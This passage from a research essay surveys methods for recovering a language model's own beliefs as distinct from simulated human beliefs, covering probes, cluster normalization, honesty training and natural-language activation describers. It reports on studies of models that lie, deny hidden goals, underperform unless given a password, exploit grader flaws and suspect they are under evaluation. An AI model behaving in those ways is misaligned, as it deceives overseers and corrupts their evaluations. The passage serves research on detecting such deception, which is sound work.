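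This proposal depends on separating the liar's representations from the honest ones when both are in the same network, and Burns only sketched how to do that. It also doesn't apply to sincere mistakes. Someone who wrongly trusts the polygraph doesn't know which of their beliefs are wrong, while a psychologist may know where the public is wrong. In that case, the better-informed party's representations should predict the disagreements more accurately, which is the opposite of the pattern for a liar. A researcher would have to know whether the rival direction corresponds to a liar or to a mistaken person before interpreting the result.

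Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would help much, because nobody can confirm that the model's own belief is on it. They say this is probably one of their main disagreements with CCS's developers. A recovered feature could represent the beliefs of some simulated believer who agrees with human raters on most of a data set. They add that this matters even to someone who only wants good predictions, because the simulated believers may disagree about important predictions that nobody can check yet.

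They say three things would make them more optimistic, one of which is an objective test for whether the list contains the model's own knowledge. One approach would be to train a model on facts that researchers invented, so that no one outside the experiment could believe them, and check whether any listed direction classifies them as true. If none did, the list would be missing something. But finding one wouldn't be conclusive, since the model might store the invented facts as the beliefs of whoever wrote the training documents.

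### Easy labels and many probes

Labels from easy questions are a natural source of extra information. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on the sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on labelled number comparisons. They hoped that CCS would find the features that stand out in the hard task, and that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant ones such as political leaning, which has no bearing on whether 7 is greater than 5.

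They also combined up to 256 probes, which either had random weights or came from PCA. One way of combining them adds the probes one at a time, and flips a probe's sign if it disagrees with the combination so far on more than half of the examples. The other gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions, in proportion to

exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

Under this rule, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the number comparisons gets about 7.4 (e²) times the weight of a probe with an AUROC of 0.75.

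The combinations sometimes helped, as those built from PCA did on the political statements, but no method was reliable across the tests. Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the probes to keep those with widely spread scores from dominating, but this lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems with a professor's endorsement.

Easy labels did best on a test with very unbalanced data, where the task was to recognize sequences of computer commands that download and run malicious software. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the probe trained only on number comparisons, which reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it never used the unbalanced data. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 there with balanced data.

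These methods do little to help with the hardest choice, which is between the model-belief direction and the human-belief direction. People know that 7 is greater than 5, so both directions fit the easy labels equally well, and the weighting rule treats them alike. Combining probes by agreement could make the problem worse. If the human belief moves the activations three times as far as the model's own, most random probes will pick up more of the human belief, and aligning their signs will strengthen it. Easy labels are still useful for removing features that nobody would mistake for a belief.

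A researcher commenting on Burns's essay made a reasonable case for using the available labels anyway, arguing that they can only make a method more likely to work. The researcher added that if a method needs the labels to perform well, people should probably assume it has overfitted. On this view, unsupervised methods are mostly useful as a check.

### Normalizing by cluster

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries to remove distracting features before training the probe. It averages the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels anything that takes opposite values in the two halves, and clusters the pairs by these averages. It then normalizes the positive and negative halves separately within each cluster and trains an unsupervised probe on the differences between the two halves of each pair.

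The example with bananas and sheds shows how this should work. As before, the first three numbers in each activation are the answer, the added word and the XOR of the two. The fourth, t, is 1 if the completed text is true and −1 if it is false.

| Text ends in | Activation | Average for its half and cluster | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1, t) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, t) |
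| negative. Banana | (−1, 1, −1, t) | (−1, 1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, t) |
| positive. Shed | (1, −1, −1, t) | (1, −1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, t) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1, t) | (−1, −1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, t) |

Ordinary normalization left the XOR in place. Here it disappears, because it has the same value throughout each half of a cluster. Truth survives because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. (The method also divides by the standard deviation, which I leave out of the table since it changes only the scale.)

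A person's belief survives normalization for the same reason. It takes opposite values in the two halves, so it cancels in the average and the clustering can't sort by it. Cluster normalization should therefore help against an opinion written into the prompt, which is the same in both halves, but not against the human-belief direction.

The evidence is discouraging even for written opinions. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, the method did not appreciably help either CCS or PCA against the professor's endorsement. One possible reason is that the clusters formed around other conspicuous differences between the mathematics problems, such as subject and length, instead of the endorsement.

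### A difference in mechanism

If a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates, researchers could look for that difference directly. Farquhar and colleagues say that evidence of such a difference would change their minds, but they tried and could not think of a property that belongs to a model's own knowledge and not to knowledge in general. They add that such a difference is even less likely to exist if a language model is nothing but simulated characters.

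The best candidate so far is the pair of selectors, one for belief and one for reality, that Steele and colleagues found in stories where a narrator states what is real. A natural next step is to test whether the reality selector also controls answers that the model has to work out, such as whether 91 is prime. If so, the selector would be tracking more than what the narrator states; otherwise, the model might use one mechanism to follow a narrator and another to reach its own conclusions.

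Model size matters for such experiments because small models can seem to track what a character saw without doing so. One of the 3-billion-parameter models that Steele and colleagues tested was right 87 per cent of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the relevant person acted first or last, because it was partly repeating the most recent colour. Researchers looking for a belief mechanism in that model could easily have found one for recency instead.

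The two directions might also differ in stability, since representations of other people's beliefs are more sensitive to wording than the all-knowing view is. A researcher could reword each question many times and prefer the candidate direction whose readings change least. But *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that representations of belief become more reliable with model size and with training to follow instructions, so this gap may narrow. And a typical human's belief about polygraphs appears in a lot of text, which could make it far more stable than a character's belief about a pitcher of milk.

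Measuring which direction affects the model's behaviour may not identify the model's own belief, because the human-belief direction should affect it too. A model that predicts human writing needs to use what people believe. A direction can also influence a model's answers without accurately separating true statements from false ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested directions by moving the activations along them just before the model completed a statement, and measuring how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The paper's own direction for "true" had the largest effect, at 0.44 on a standardized scale. Bürger and colleagues' direction came close, at 0.41, although it did poorly at classifying statements.

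### Asking the model

Perhaps researchers can train the model to answer honestly without finding a direction. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests many ways of doing this on versions of Anthropic's Claude that lie in five different situations. In one, the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want to cause harm. In another, it has a hidden goal that it learned to deny. The researchers used no labels from these situations, reasoning that honesty matters most where nobody can check the answer.

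Training on unrelated examples of honest confession raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Quoting a statement back to the model and asking whether it was false detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 with an honesty-trained model.

Truth probes did worse. A probe on Claude Haiku 3.5, trained on honest and dishonest instructions and tested on role-play, reached an AUROC of about 0.70, or 0.82 when it read only the last token. Earlier work had reported 0.96 for a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes also did poorly on the model with the hidden goal. The researchers then stopped pursuing them, though they caution that more development might have improved the results.

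Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they establish belief mainly from behaviour. If the model answers correctly once the pressure to lie is gone, they take it to have known the answer. This suits their purposes, but it can't detect a human simulator. A model that gave the expected human answer in every context would seem to believe it and so would count as honest.

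The most informative test for this question uses a cipher. The researchers trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple letter-substitution code and to deny having received any. With the honesty training and prompt, the model was honest in roughly 80 per cent of cases or more, and in one example it revealed that its instruction was to "treat each moment like high drama". A reporter simulating an overseer who couldn't read the code couldn't have given this answer, but one simulating a person with some knowledge of ciphers and a few minutes to decode the instruction could have.

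There is also some evidence that models confess because a confession seems expected. One of the models solved mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. When researchers had it continue the conversation after it had answered wrongly without the password, it admitted the mistake 77 per cent of the time. It also falsely admitted to mistakes in 40 per cent of its correct answers.

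### Describing the activations

Another approach is to train a second model to read the first one's activations and describe them in ordinary language. Unlike a probe's numerical output, a description can include who holds a belief. For example, it could contain both "people think the polygraph works" and "the evidence is against it".

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such descriptions contain anything that a reader couldn't get from the original text. It compared two existing description methods with a model that saw only the text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the better method averaged 64 per cent accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the text-only model. With Ministral 8B, it averaged 61 per cent, and the text-only model averaged 68.

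They then trained the target model on invented people, so that it contained information the describer lacked. In one version, they shuffled the attributes so that a person's name no longer gave a clue to their country or favourite food. The describer mostly got these wrong, and its answers fitted the original, unshuffled attributes better. In another version, both the people and their attributes were made up, and the describer scored zero, even after they trained it on an extended set of the same kind of facts. A linear probe on the target's activations reached 25 per cent, where guessing would give 10, so the activations contained at least some of the information.

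Li and colleagues found that a describer tends to rely on what it learned in training when the activations contain something unfamiliar. If it learned mostly from human writing, its descriptions in those cases may well reflect the common human view, which is a problem if it is supposed to report what people don't know.

The methods they tested had no training objective that penalized such guesses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses an objective that should penalize them. A describer turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor that sees only the text produces an estimate ĥ of h. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training reduces the average squared distance |h − ĥ|². No human marks the descriptions right or wrong, so this training doesn't directly reward agreement with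 what people think.

Without initial training, the describer produces nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one, then trained the describer on these descriptions. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. After the main training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

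The descriptions contained many false details, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. The text has some connection to the model's behaviour. The researchers edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude planning a rhyme, turned both versions back into activations, and pushed the model's activations along the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

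### Whether a describer gives the expected answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to trust a describer over the model's answer to a follow-up question. The describer receives a single activation instead of the whole conversation, so it has less material for drawing its own conclusions. Its training also rewards a full account of the activation, so its descriptions may be honest even when the model's answers would not be. The main danger they name is that the describer could infer more than the activation contains.

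Their most relevant tests concern whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions mentioned this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those the model never voiced it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, but it would also make a human reader less suspicious, so this result can't show whether the descriptions reflect the model's view or a human's. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations is a better test because it leaves the prompt unchanged. This raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. However, the describer may only have detected the concept that the researchers added.

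They also gave the tool to an AI agent investigating a model with a hidden goal, which was to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it. The model had learned about these flaws from fictional documents. The agent found the root cause without access to those documents, and the describer's training to describe activations hadn't included them either. But the describer had started as a copy of the model, so its weights contained the same knowledge. Although this hardly matters to an investigator who only needs to find the hidden goal, the description might have come from what the describer knew instead of from the activation.

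Salience affects this method too. Suppose the human belief moves an activation 3 units along one direction and the model's own belief moves it 1 unit along a perpendicular one, each up or down equally often. The total variation is 9 + 1 = 10. If the two beliefs agree on 95 per cent of questions, a description can give only the human belief, and the reconstructor can use the same answer for the model's belief. That answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, with a squared error of 2² = 4, so the average error is 0.2 and the description accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

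So a describer could do very well overall while leaving out the model's disagreements with people. But on the rare questions where they disagree, it loses 4 out of 10 for the omission, so training pushes strongly toward correcting it if such questions come up often enough. This is an advantage over a reporter trained on human labels, which loses accuracy on those questions when it reports what the model knows. It may therefore help to include many known misconceptions and obscure facts in the describer's training text.

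None of these tests sets a popular misconception against what the model knows. A test that did would use psychological myths that the model rejects and machine-checked results that contradicted expert opinion, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The describer should start from a copy of the model that predates those results, so that it can't recall the answers. If its descriptions still contained the correct answers, they must have come from the activations or from the describer's own reasoning.
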